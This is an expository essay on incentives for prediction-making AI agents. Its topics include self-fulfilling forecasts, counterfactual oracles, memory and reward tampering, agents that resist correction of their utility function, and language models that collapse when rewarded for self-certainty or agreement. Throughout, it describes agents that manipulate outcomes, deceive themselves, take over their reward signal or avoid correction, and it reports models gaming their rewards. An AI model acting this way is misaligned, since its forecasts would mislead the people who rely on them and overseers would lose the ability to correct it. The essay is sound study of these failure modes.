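Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper score avoids the problem. For any such score and any self-consistent forecast that gives every outcome some probability, there is a possible world in which that forecast is the only honest one but another forecast scores better. This is true even if a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the actual probabilities.

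They also show that these worlds are common. If a suitably smooth random process determines how the chances depend on the forecast, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being honest, leaving aside forecasts that rule out an outcome completely. The example with 0.3 + 0.4*r* is a coincidence that would almost never occur under these assumptions.

How dishonest the agent becomes depends on its influence. For the Brier score and two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual chance is at most

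influence × distance of the forecast from one half,

where influence is the most that the chance changes per unit of change in the forecast. In the example with 0.56 + 0.2*r*, the forecast is 0.267 above one half, so the gap can be at most 0.2 × 0.267, or 0.053. The actual gap is exactly that.

When the chance changes linearly with the forecast, the largest possible gap between the two is 0.05 for an influence of 0.1 and 0.25 for an influence of 0.5. The gap shrinks for influences above 0.5, because the forecast can't go above 1 and the event follows it more closely. An agent with an influence of 0.9 can be wrong by at most 0.05, but only because it can make almost any forecast come true, so a small error doesn't show that an agent has little influence.

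Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes in 948 randomly generated worlds. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. This error was only loosely related to the agent's influence (correlation 0.31) and depended more on where the honest forecast lay. These are toy worlds, and real readers don't respond to forecasts at random, so the average mainly shows that large errors can occur without carefully chosen examples.

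### Repairing the score

The designer could try a score with much heavier penalties for small errors. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for events with two outcomes and a given limit on the agent's influence, a proper score of this kind can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes.

The importance of accuracy then varies greatly between forecasts. With an influence of 0.6 and a permitted error of 0.01, their formula makes accuracy about 1,200 times as important near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. Halving the permitted error raises this ratio to about 1.4 million. A system trained on such a score might learn very little about events with a probability near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that achieves the same accuracy has this exponential growth, so changing the formula would not avoid the problem.

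With three or more outcomes, no such score exists. Every score leaves some error possible, and when the influence is small, the possible error is at least proportional to it. The designer could split a question with three outcomes into several yes-or-no questions, but the agent would then gain from steering one event to improve its score on another, as in the case of Emily below.

### Honest forecasts of a bank run

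An honest forecaster can still do harm if more than one forecast is self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The chance of a run is

*r* − 1.5(*r* − 0.1)(*r* − 0.6)(*r* − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all come true. A forecaster that restricts itself to honest forecasts and maximises its Brier score has no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, since both have a penalty of 0.09. The bank's customers would care a great deal.

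The result is worse without the restriction. By the same formula, forecasting a run with certainty makes its chance 0.946. The expected penalty is then 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. An agent that maximises its score would therefore announce a bank run, and one would almost certainly follow.

The run really happens and the agent sees it, so the agent hasn't tampered with a sensor. It has become certain of the outcome by bringing it about. Steering the world this way may require the agent to stay engaged with it, so engagement alone doesn't make an accuracy-seeking agent safe or useful.

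### Deterministic events

In all these examples, the event remains partly random whatever the agent forecasts. If the forecast completely determines the event, the agent can steer the event without saying anything false. Suppose a shop sells out whenever the forecast probability of its selling out is above one half, and otherwise does not. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are then both honest and perfectly accurate. The agent's score gives it no reason to prefer one to the other, so whether the shop sells out will depend on some accident of the agent's design.

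A deterministic environment can also make an honest forecast impossible. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, describe Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her if and only if she thinks her chance of promotion is below one half. Whatever probability she gives, she knows that the right answer is 0 or 1, but giving that answer would make it wrong. Her expected Brier penalty can never fall below 0.25, the same minimum as for a fair coin.

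The earlier limit on errors in deterministic environments doesn't apply to Alice, because it assumed that the environment doesn't receive the agent's guess. She could know everything about her boss and still be wrong every time. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a self-consistent forecast always exists if the chance of the event varies continuously with the forecast. Alice has none because her boss's decision flips at a forecast of one half.

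### The garden of imps

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for beliefs. In 2013, Hilary Greaves described a case that Konek and Levinstein discuss at length. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she gives probability *x* to there being a child in front of her, there is a probability of 1 − 0.5*x* that each of the ten will come outside.

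If Emily believes what she sees, *x* is 1 and each of the other children has an even chance of coming out. She can't do better than a probability of 0.5 for each, so her total expected Brier penalty is 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she persuades herself that there is no child in front of her, she is completely wrong about that child, for a penalty of 1. But the other ten are then certain to come out, and she can predict all of them perfectly. In general, her expected penalty is

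(1 − *x*)² + 10 × (1 − 0.5*x*) × 0.5*x* = 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*²,

which rises from 1 at *x* = 0 to 2.5 at *x* = 1. Believing her eyes is the least accurate thing she can do.

The result depends on the number of children and on the score. With four children in the summerhouse, honesty and complete denial would have the same penalty, and with three, honesty would be better. Under the logarithmic score, completely denying that the child she sees is there would bring an infinite penalty. But Emily could lower *x* to 0.1 and expect 3.3 bits of surprise about that child and 2.9 about the other ten. Her total of 6.2 bits would still be better than the 10 bits she expects if she is honest. Konek and Levinstein accept that a case of this kind exists for every measure of accuracy.

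Greaves also described cases that depend on a single belief. In one, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Any level of confidence therefore matches his chance of success, but his expected penalty is lowest if he is certain of success or certain of failure. Greaves criticises the view that the aim of accuracy explains which beliefs are rational. Joyce and Weatherson point out that only one of her cases, the garden of imps, is a problem for every version of that view.

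### Should beliefs fit the world?

Konek and Levinstein reply that accuracy can be used to evaluate either the act of adopting a belief or the belief itself. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and he puts margarine in his basket, he has made a mistake. But if he picks up margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in her record, and she should correct that rather than the basket.

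An action is good if it makes the world fit what someone wants, while a belief is good if it fits the world as it is. A belief is no better for having caused the fact that makes it true. Konek and Levinstein therefore call a person irrational if, given her evidence, she ought to think that some other set of beliefs is more accurate than her own.

Emily fails this test if she denies that the child is there. The other ten are then certain to come out, so a probability of 1 for all eleven would be perfectly accurate, while her own beliefs have a penalty of 1. If she believes her eyes, she passes, because no other beliefs fit the resulting chances better. Her penalty is higher, at 2.5, but all of it comes from the randomness of what the other children will do.

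The same test rejects steering in the first example. An agent that forecasts 1 makes the chance 0.8, and given that chance, 0.8 would have been a better forecast. Only a forecast of 0.5 passes. The test is the same condition as self-consistency, so the forecasts that meet Konek and Levinstein's standard for rational belief are the ones that Oesterheld and colleagues call honest.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects that a person who follows this advice knowingly gives up accuracy, so the advice can't explain why rational beliefs are a good means to accuracy. Konek and Levinstein answer by comparing belief to choosing a gift. Someone who wants to give his partner a gift she desires could buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her desire socks. The gift would match her desire very well, but he would have achieved the match in the wrong way. Finding out what she already wants is a better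 way to choose a gift, even though it might produce a worse match.

Another objection is that their standard gives no guidance, since it permits Bob any level of confidence and leaves Alice with no acceptable one. Konek and Levinstein reply that judgments of rationality concern the state a person has ended up in, not how she should get there, and that some situations can make every option irrational. They compare Alice to someone choosing between two buttons that detect which one she prefers and always pay more for the other.

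Their treatment of Emily also needs an extra principle, because if she really gives probability 0 to there being a child in front of her, she might judge her beliefs perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein require her to use what she knows about the true chances, even where her own beliefs depart from them. They admit in a footnote that this principle fails if someone bribes her to form false beliefs about the chances.

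The most important part of their argument for a designer is their concession that Emily should deny the child if she is choosing an act and cares only about accuracy. They add that one could also evaluate building a particle accelerator or reading one's sister's diary by how much accuracy it would bring. An agent that maximises epistemic utility is choosing acts, and publishing a forecast is one of them. Telling it that its beliefs ought to fit the world won't help while it is also rewarded for making the world fit its beliefs.

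### How training creates the incentive

Training gives a predictor an incentive to influence outcomes only if it rewards the effects of the predictor's forecasts. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes between guessing something that is already fixed and forecasting something that is still open. A language model that learns by guessing the next word of an existing document can't change that word. But if customers read a system's forecast of tomorrow's withdrawals from their bank, the forecast can change how much they withdraw, and therefore the data the system learns from.

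Even when the event is open, a training method that uses the Brier score can ignore the forecast's influence on the event. Suppose that in the first example the agent currently forecasts 0.6, so that the chance is 0.56. One method moves the forecast slightly towards whatever happened. Because the event happens slightly less often than the agent forecasts, the forecast falls on average and ends up near 0.5. Trial and error also uses the Brier score, but it takes the forecast's influence into account, because it tries several forecasts and reinforces those with the lowest penalties. A forecast of 0.7 has a lower expected penalty than 0.6 (0.242 compared with 0.248), so the forecast rises and ends up at 1.

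Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, methods that treat the outcome's probabilities as fixed while improving the forecast converge to self-consistent forecasts. If the agent repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that results from it, a starting value of 0.9 becomes 0.74, then 0.64, then 0.59, and approaches 0.5.

They find something similar for prediction markets, where traders bet on an event and the price serves as a forecast. If each trader is small, the market's forecast is close to self-consistent, because a small trader can barely move the price and so gains little by trying to influence the event.

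This kind of learning fits Abram Demski's point that a learning process need not plan ahead, since it corrects the last error without taking the next forecast's effects into account. But it can still arrive at a harmful self-fulfilling forecast. In the bank example, repeated correction leads to 0.1 from any starting value below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any value above it, so a bad starting value is enough to produce a bank run even though the training doesn't favour one.

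A short planning horizon does not provide the same safeguard. In the first example, the forecast affects the event it is scored on, so an agent that maximizes only its next score will still forecast 0 or 1. The agent has to disregard its influence on the current event as well as on later ones.

### Incentives that stay hidden

A recommendation system's influence on its users can accumulate over time. If its designers score it on how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by learning more about its users, or by changing who uses it and what they like. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that the system's own outputs change the data it later receives.

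The paper calls an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there. A recommender that learns only to predict the next click may never exploit the fact that people's tastes can change. But changing the learning algorithm or training regime could reveal the incentive, even if the designers keep the same measure of accuracy.

For example, suppose a company runs several forecasters of the event whose chance is 0.2 + 0.6*r*. All of them learn by correcting their errors, but from different starting values and at different speeds. A fast learner soon reaches 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25. A forecaster that starts at 1 and barely learns has an expected penalty close to 0.20. If the company regularly compares the forecasters' results and copies the best one, it will select a forecaster that steers the event, even though no forecaster planned to do so and no single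 correction rewarded it.

The company wouldn't notice this selection if it looked only at the scores, which would improve. Comparing forecasts with how often the events occur would reveal the problem here, because the winner forecasts 1 and the event happens 80% of the time. That check wouldn't catch a forecaster that had caused the bank run by honestly forecasting 0.9.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

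To remove the incentive, the designer can cut the connection between what people read and what the agent earns. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, an AI system that answers questions as if it expected nobody to read the answer. Applied to forecasts, it could work like this:

1. The oracle writes down its forecast.
2. A random device decides whether to erase it, with a probability of, for example, 1%.
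3. If the device erases the forecast, nobody reads it. After the event, the program scores the forecast against what happened.
4. If the device doesn't erase the forecast, people can read and use it, but the oracle receives no score.

The oracle can earn a score only if nobody has read its forecast, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, one where people read the forecast and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy without readers, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world.

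Suppose the bank would have a 5% chance of a run if nobody saw a forecast. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 5%. Once customers read this, the chance rises to 8.5% by the formula above, so the published forecast is slightly too low. This does much less harm than an agent that forecasts a certain run and so raises the chance to 95%.

The error can be much larger when readers respond strongly. If a road has a 90% chance of a traffic jam when nobody sees a forecast, the oracle will forecast 90%. Drivers may then avoid the road and reduce the chance to 20%. The forecast was useful as a warning, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of risks should defeat themselves in this way. But drivers can't learn from this oracle how busy the road will be after everyone has seen the forecast.

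Erasure also makes feedback scarce. With an erasure rate of 1%, the oracle gets only about ten scores from 1,000 forecasts. A higher rate would speed up learning but deprive people of more forecasts, including warnings they need.

The designer must also score each forecast separately. An oracle that maximises its total score over many days could use a forecast that people read today to make tomorrow's events more predictable, which would raise its score if the device erases tomorrow's forecast. Leaks would cause a similar problem. If a second copy of the oracle publishes the same forecast, people can still read it even when the device erases the first copy's answer.

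*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasure happens only in the world the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every answer. But the oracle then depends on its model of a world without readers. If people always read the answers, it never observes that world directly and has less opportunity to correct mistakes about it.

### Limiting or randomising the influence

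Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can transmit only a little information. An oracle that must choose one of eight prepared answers transmits at most 3 bits, too little for a persuasive argument. This limits what the oracle can bring about, but doesn't remove its incentive to steer events. For example, a one-bit warning that a bank will fail could start a run.

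Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead changes the score. He adds audits to the usual setup for forecasting events with two outcomes, and constructs a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation. The restriction to two outcomes matters because of the proof that no proper score can eliminate the problem when there are three.

Randomness can also help when forecasts guide a choice between actions. Suppose a doctor will prescribe whichever of two drugs has the better forecast. Drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 10%. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor prescribes A, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it instead gives A a false 5% chance of a cure and B its true 10%, the doctor prescribes B and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. The lie about A goes untested because no patient takes A. Hudson pointed out this incentive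 to steer people.

Oesterheld and colleagues mention a proposal by Chen and others that the decision maker should sometimes choose at random. The doctor could prescribe the less promising drug to 1% of patients and give errors in those cases 99 times as much weight. The weights would cancel the difference in probability, so the forecaster would expect the same penalty whichever drug its forecasts favoured, and it could lower that penalty only by being accurate about both. But the doctor would actually have to give one patient in a hundred the drug they expected to be worse.

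## Tampering with the score, the memory or the beliefs

A delusion box changes what an agent observes, but not the agent itself. In the arguments so far, the agent's memory accurately recorded its observations, its beliefs changed only through learning, and the program that computed its score worked as the designer intended. But a real agent's code and memory are physically part of the world it acts in, so the agent or something else may be able to change them.

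### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code in the inner environment and have an imaginary, infinitely fast computer run it. Each action now includes a proposed new version of the agent's code, and the environment returns the code that will choose the next action, which may differ from the proposal. When the agent plans, it takes into account that the new code will choose its later actions, but it still values the results with its present utility function and prior.

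For comparison, they define a survival agent, which earns 1 for every step its original code is intact. The prediction-seeking agent's perfect score lasts only as long as its code keeps the delusion box running, so they expect it to behave much like the survival agent, apart from the dilemma about blinding itself to danger.

Ring and Orseau argue that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, one action makes the environment delete the agent's code for a single step and then restore it. Once the agent considers the deletion likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it wouldn't find out if the action had become harmless.

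How much the prediction-seeking agent cares about its code depends on what would replace it. The simpleton that Ring and Orseau consider lets real observations through, which leads to errors. If the simpleton instead kept the box showing a blank picture, the original prior would soon predict every observation, and the agent would lose almost nothing. It could even propose such a replacement itself. (This case isn't in the paper, but it follows from the way the agent values the future.)

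The knowledge-seeking agent would object to the same replacement as long as it had something left to learn, because a blank picture wouldn't help it rule out any more environments. Ring and Orseau conclude that the threat to its code makes it more timid but doesn't otherwise change its goal.

### False memories

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent's memory but not its code. They first consider agents that assume their memories are genuine, and ask whether such an agent could discover that its memories are not.

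The agent has one useful way to check its memory, which lists its past actions and observations. It can work out what it would have done after each observation, and if the list contains an action it wouldn't have taken, the memory is false.

A memory can pass this test and still be false. For example, the environment could let the memory grow by ten entries, delete the last five, change the final observation that remains, and then repeat this. The agent would have taken every action in the memory. After 1,000 steps, the agent would have a consistent memory of about 500 of them, and the environment would have altered it about 100 times.

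A reliable watch would reveal the missing entries, so the environment would have to fill the gap with invented ones, including actions that the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring argue that this is possible for the prediction-seeking agent. In a deterministic environment, the agent eventually stops making errors, and its behaviour can become simple enough for a program to reproduce. The environment could then prepare one memory in which every observation was 0 and another in which every observation was 1, and switch between them at each step forever without the agent noticing. The same argument applies to a reward-maximising agent in environments where it stops exploring.

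Orseau and Ring argue that, for the knowledge-seeking agent, the environment can make only finitely many changes that pass both tests. If a program could always predict the agent's actions, there would be some other action that the agent never took. Two candidate environments could differ only in what that action does, and the agent would never find out which was true. This would contradict the 2011 theorem about how well the agent explores. Orseau and Ring admit that they haven't ruled out a program that turns the agent's genuine memory into a false one by some mechanical rule, without predicting its actions.

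The result is also less reassuring than it sounds. A finite number of changes can still be large, and a single false memory may mislead the agent for the rest of its life. More importantly, the argument needs an agent that no program can imitate. Any agent that runs on a real computer is itself a program. An environment with a copy of it and enough computing power could feed the copy invented observations and write down what it does, which would produce a false memory that passes every test. (Orseau and Ring don't discuss this, but their argument uses the fact that the ideal agent's actions can't be computed.)

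Altered memories can also give an agent a reason to act at random. In another of their examples, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same contents after every unrewarded step and rewards only an action that differs from the one the agent took at step 2. A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it has the same memory, so it never earns the reward. If there are two actions, an agent that tosses a coin earns the reward half the time. The action could also be a guess, so an agent rewarded for correct guesses can have this problem too.

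An agent that knows its memory may be false has to consider which environments would have produced that memory, without knowing how many steps have passed. Orseau and Ring suggest giving each step a weight, with earlier steps counting more, and adding up the weights of the steps at which an environment would produce exactly this memory. The total is the memory's probability in that environment. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the probability is 1 for an environment that always produces the memory and 1/1,024 for one that produces it only at the tenth step. Different weights would lead the agent to different beliefs, and Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no perfect way to choose them.

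The agent could also write the false memory itself. If it wanted to feel sure that a door was locked, it could record an observation of a locked door and then erase every trace of having done so.

### Would the agent make itself certain?

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the door being locked, and its reward is based on the Brier score. By its current beliefs, making itself certain that the door is locked would raise its expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30, just as exaggerating its forecast would, so it should not change those beliefs.

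After the change, however, the agent would be certain that its belief was perfectly accurate. If it chooses by how accurate it will later consider itself to be, it will go ahead. Here is how the choice compares with consulting a sensor that is right 90% of the time:

| Option | Expected penalty by present beliefs | Expected penalty by later beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Consult the sensor | 0.084 | 0.084 |
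| Make itself certain | 0.30 | 0 |

Both ways of judging agree about the sensor, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule already expects its later estimates to be right on average. The two ways disagree only when the agent changes its beliefs without evidence. In that case, an agent that relies on its later beliefs would rather deceive itself than look at the door.

The choice of score still matters for an agent that judges by its present beliefs. The logarithmic score makes the refusal much firmer, because false certainty would bring an infinite penalty. A reward for correct guesses makes the refusal weaker, because the agent would guess "locked" with or without the change and, by its present beliefs, would be right 70% of the time either way. It therefore loses nothing on this guess by becoming certain, and refuses only if it expects to need its doubt later, for example to respond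 properly to new evidence.

Hibbard's model-based agent has a utility equal to its confidence in its best guess. If it evaluated future outcomes using the model it would have at that time, it could raise its utility from 0.7 to 1 by editing the model.

Judging by present beliefs doesn't rule out all self-deception. In the garden of imps, Emily can work out from her present beliefs that denying that there is a child in front of her would lower her total penalty.

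### Which utility function judges the future?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar result about agents that can change their own goals. The paper gives the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The program can type a command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

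"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three ways for an agent to plan. A "hedonistic" agent values each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. For this agent, switching to a function that always returns 1 is an optimal plan. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the plan is worth 10, the most any plan could be worth.

An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but plans as if changes to itself would not affect its later behaviour. It is indifferent to changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts how its changed self would act. If the chess program were realistic, it would expect its changed self to play badly, which would be worse according to its current utility function.

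Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of it will choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. The agent may still change itself in harmless ways, such as making its code run faster. Hibbard had earlier shown only that one optimal plan involves no self-modification, which left open whether other optimal plans might be harmful.

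The theorem doesn't cover the agent that makes itself certain, because it assumes that changes to the agent leave its beliefs unchanged. Applying the same reasoning to beliefs is an inference, but the door calculation supports it in simple cases. An agent that judges a change by its present beliefs has the same protection as one that judges it by its present goals.

This protection has drawbacks. A realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct a mistake in its utility function. It may also stop exploring. Designers sometimes make an agent take random actions so that it doesn't settle too early on a wrong view of the world. These actions usually lower the utility the agent expects, so it may remove the rule that produces them. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would have a clear reason to do this, since exploring only adds errors.

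The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board display or the win signal. Its utility function would stay the same, but the input would be false.

### Keeping the beliefs the reward was made for

In their later analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish between protecting a reward function and accepting corrections to it. In their grid world, the user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially favours collecting rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function directly by stepping on certain tiles.

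An ordinary reinforcement learning agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and knows that it will later act on any new one, leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user. If it instead plans as if it will always act on its current reward function, it neither uses the tiles nor avoids the user.

A belief-based reward raises a similar choice, since it depends on interpreting the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose one number in the agent's model represents whether the door is locked. If the agent retrains its model, that number might come to represent something else, but the reward function would still treat it as the state of the lock. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its model as it is. That protects the model from tampering but might make the agent resist training that would improve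 its beliefs.

The design described earlier, in which the agent plans as if its model will never change, avoids this problem but gives the agent no reason to protect the model from accidents. Everitt and colleagues' results assume that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the model and respond to it, the agent might have a reason to change it after all.

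### A score in somebody else's records

An agent that evaluates its own future can do so with the beliefs and goals it was designed to use. In ordinary reinforcement learning, though, a separate program calculates the score, and the agent learns from the number it receives. A weather forecaster that can edit this number can give itself a perfect score without learning anything more about the weather.

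The same is true whatever the designer chooses to measure. The argument that knowledge can't be faked applies to the information-seeking agent's calculation of utility from its own beliefs, but not to a number in a file that someone has labelled "information gained".

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains why experience won't teach the agent to respect the difference. Suppose people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent has to work out what satisfied them. It could have been something in the world, or it could have been the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute the second possibility, because whenever the agent receives a large reward, somebody or something has sent it. The agent therefore has a reason to take over the sending.

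The temptation depends on how much honest reward the agent expects. Ring and Orseau's formula for the delusion box gives a rough comparison, if the rewards run from 0 to 1 and altering the record works like using the box:

| What the designer rewards | Honest reward per step | Agent alters the record at the latest when this sure that it can |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of a deterministic world it has nearly learned | 0.99 | 99% |
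| Correct predictions of a fair coin | 0.5 | 67% |
| Information gain, with nothing left to learn | 0 | 50% |

Learning therefore has opposite effects. An agent rewarded for accuracy in a deterministic world gains less and less by cheating as its predictions improve. An agent rewarded for information gain has the most to gain by cheating after it has learned everything, because its honest reward has run out. (This comparison isn't in the literature.)

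Cohen and colleagues discuss possible remedies, such as making agents short-sighted, risk-averse or imitative of people, but have concerns about each. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they also conclude, under two assumptions, that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. That conclusion is much stronger than the claim that the agent has a reason to tamper. Cohen asks whether researchers could design agents to which the assumptions don't apply.

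Designers can also isolate or encrypt the program that calculates the score. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find ways around most defences. But it makes tampering harder, which may be enough for an agent with limited abilities.

### Rewarding a language model for being certain

Researchers often train language models on mathematics problems by rewarding final answers that match a known solution. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead based the reward on self-certainty, a measure of how certain the model is.

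A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from equal, averaged over the whole response, and its calculation does not use the correct answer. With only four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each would score 0 bits, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.62, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would score 3.0.

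The training set contained 7,500 problems. For each problem, the model wrote seven solutions, and training made it more likely to write solutions like the ones with above-average certainty. A penalty kept it from moving too far from the original model. Zhao and colleagues compared this with rewarding correct answers and with rewarding the answer that the model gave most often. These are the percentages that a model with about 3 billion parameters got right on two mathematics tests and two programming tests:

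| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding a model for certainty worked nearly as well on mathematics as rewarding it for correct answers, and better on programming, although it had trained only on mathematics. This is possible because a model's certainty is some evidence that it is right. Training on certainty improves accuracy as long as the more certain solutions are more often correct.

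Training can also break that connection. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the original model measured the certainty. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The responses became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so adding easy text raises it. If 100 tokens of a difficult solution average 10 and the model adds 100 easy tokens that average 20, the whole response averages 15.

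This didn't happen when the model being trained measured its own certainty. The fixed copy measured only how predictable it found the text, not how accurate the answer was, so the result only appears to reverse the theory, in which judging a change by present beliefs protected the agent. An agent that correctly judges by its present beliefs would see that solving an extra problem doesn't make its answer to the original one more accurate.

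Other measures of certainty failed sooner. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for low entropy in its predictions, it ended up writing the same character over and over, whatever the question. This resembles the dark room, except that the model produces the monotony itself. Its next words depend partly on what it has already written, so it can make its text more predictable by repeating itself.

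Training on self-certainty needed careful settings. With the original settings, a model with 7 billion parameters would solve a problem and then go on to an unrelated one, and this got worse with training. A simpler prompt, smaller updates and more solutions per problem fixed this. Zhao and colleagues report no sign of the model exploiting its own certainty, but at 128 problems per update, even two passes through the training set take only about 117 updates.

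Longer training gave worse results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested self-certainty on several models and subjects, with eight responses per question. A small general-purpose model collapsed completely on science questions. A model specialised in mathematics took longer to collapse on mathematics, but still did so after about 200 steps.

### Rewarding agreement

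A designer can instead ask the model the same question many times and reward it for giving its most common answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At each training step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each and earned a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the most common one for that problem.

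Before long, the model had roughly doubled its score on three sets of competition problems it hadn't trained on. When it trained on two easier sets of problems, it peaked about as high as a model trained on correct answers. On a harder set of 17,398 problems, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

During the collapse, the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. If every response to a problem ends in the same answer, they all agree and earn the maximum reward. Training on the easier set of 12,000 problems for more than two passes led to a similar collapse.

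*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to a problem towards 100%, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 12 with probability 40%, 15 with probability 35% and 20 with probability 25%. Training makes it answer 12 almost every time, so its chance of being right rises from 40% towards 100% if the correct answer is 12, but falls from 35% towards 0 if the correct answer is 15.

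This explains how the reward can help at first. Suppose a model is right 45% of the time, but its most common answer is correct on 60 out of 100 problems. If it learned to always give its most common answer, it would be right 60% of the time. Rewarding agreement can't raise its accuracy further unless learning on some problems improves its answers to others. But its accuracy can fall far below 60%, because giving the same answer to every problem earns the same reward as solving them.

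This is close to wireheading because the model casts all the votes that determine its reward. The model doesn't need to intend this. Training strengthens whatever produces agreement, and the model eventually learns to produce it without using the problem. In Africa and Ting's experiment, the language model that graded its own summaries had similar control over its reward, which also rose far above its accuracy.

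A model may still be able to reason after it stops giving right answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge before and after collapse, and those rewarded for agreement did about as well afterward. Their reasoning on mathematics problems stayed largely orderly, but they put the same kind of wrong answer in the box that the scoring program checked. Rewards for certainty or low entropy did more damage, because they concentrated the model's probabilities on very few tokens.

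Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before it collapses, using a small set of problems with known answers to choose the best moment. That works, but it brings back the check against the truth that the method was meant to replace. The 2026 study of weak supervision also found agreement unreliable over long training. Only the model specialised in mathematics remained stable, and only on mathematics. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes the question of when such training works as unsettled, and cites evidence that some reported gains come from meaningless rewards or from test problems that had leaked into the training data.

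### Checking confidence against true answers

If the designer has true answers, the model can state its confidence along with each answer, and the designer can use a proper scoring rule to check whether that confidence is justified and reduce the reward for false certainty.

The Brier score isn't enough by itself, though, because the model also chooses the answer. It can give an obviously wrong answer and report a confidence of 0, which is perfectly accurate and brings a penalty of 0. A prediction-seeking agent that watches a constant signal does much the same thing, since both choose something they can predict without error.

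The designer can prevent this by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. If the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, an honest report now earns 0.49 on average (0.7 minus the expected penalty of 0.21), compared with 0.40 for claiming certainty and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. In general, an honest report of probability *p* earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², on average. Because this grows with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely and reporting its real confidence.

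The logarithmic score doesn't combine as well with a bonus for correct answers. An honest report at 70% has an expected penalty of 0.88 in base 2, so even with a bonus of 1 the model expects −0.18 and would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose. A larger bonus only moves the problem to harder questions. With a bonus of 5, a model that has a 1% chance of being right expects 0.05 from the bonus and a penalty of 0.08. (These figures follow from the definitions of the scores.)

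Even the version with the Brier score relies on a list of true answers that the model can't change. If the model could edit the list, it could write in its own answers, report complete confidence, and earn the maximum reward of 1 on every question.
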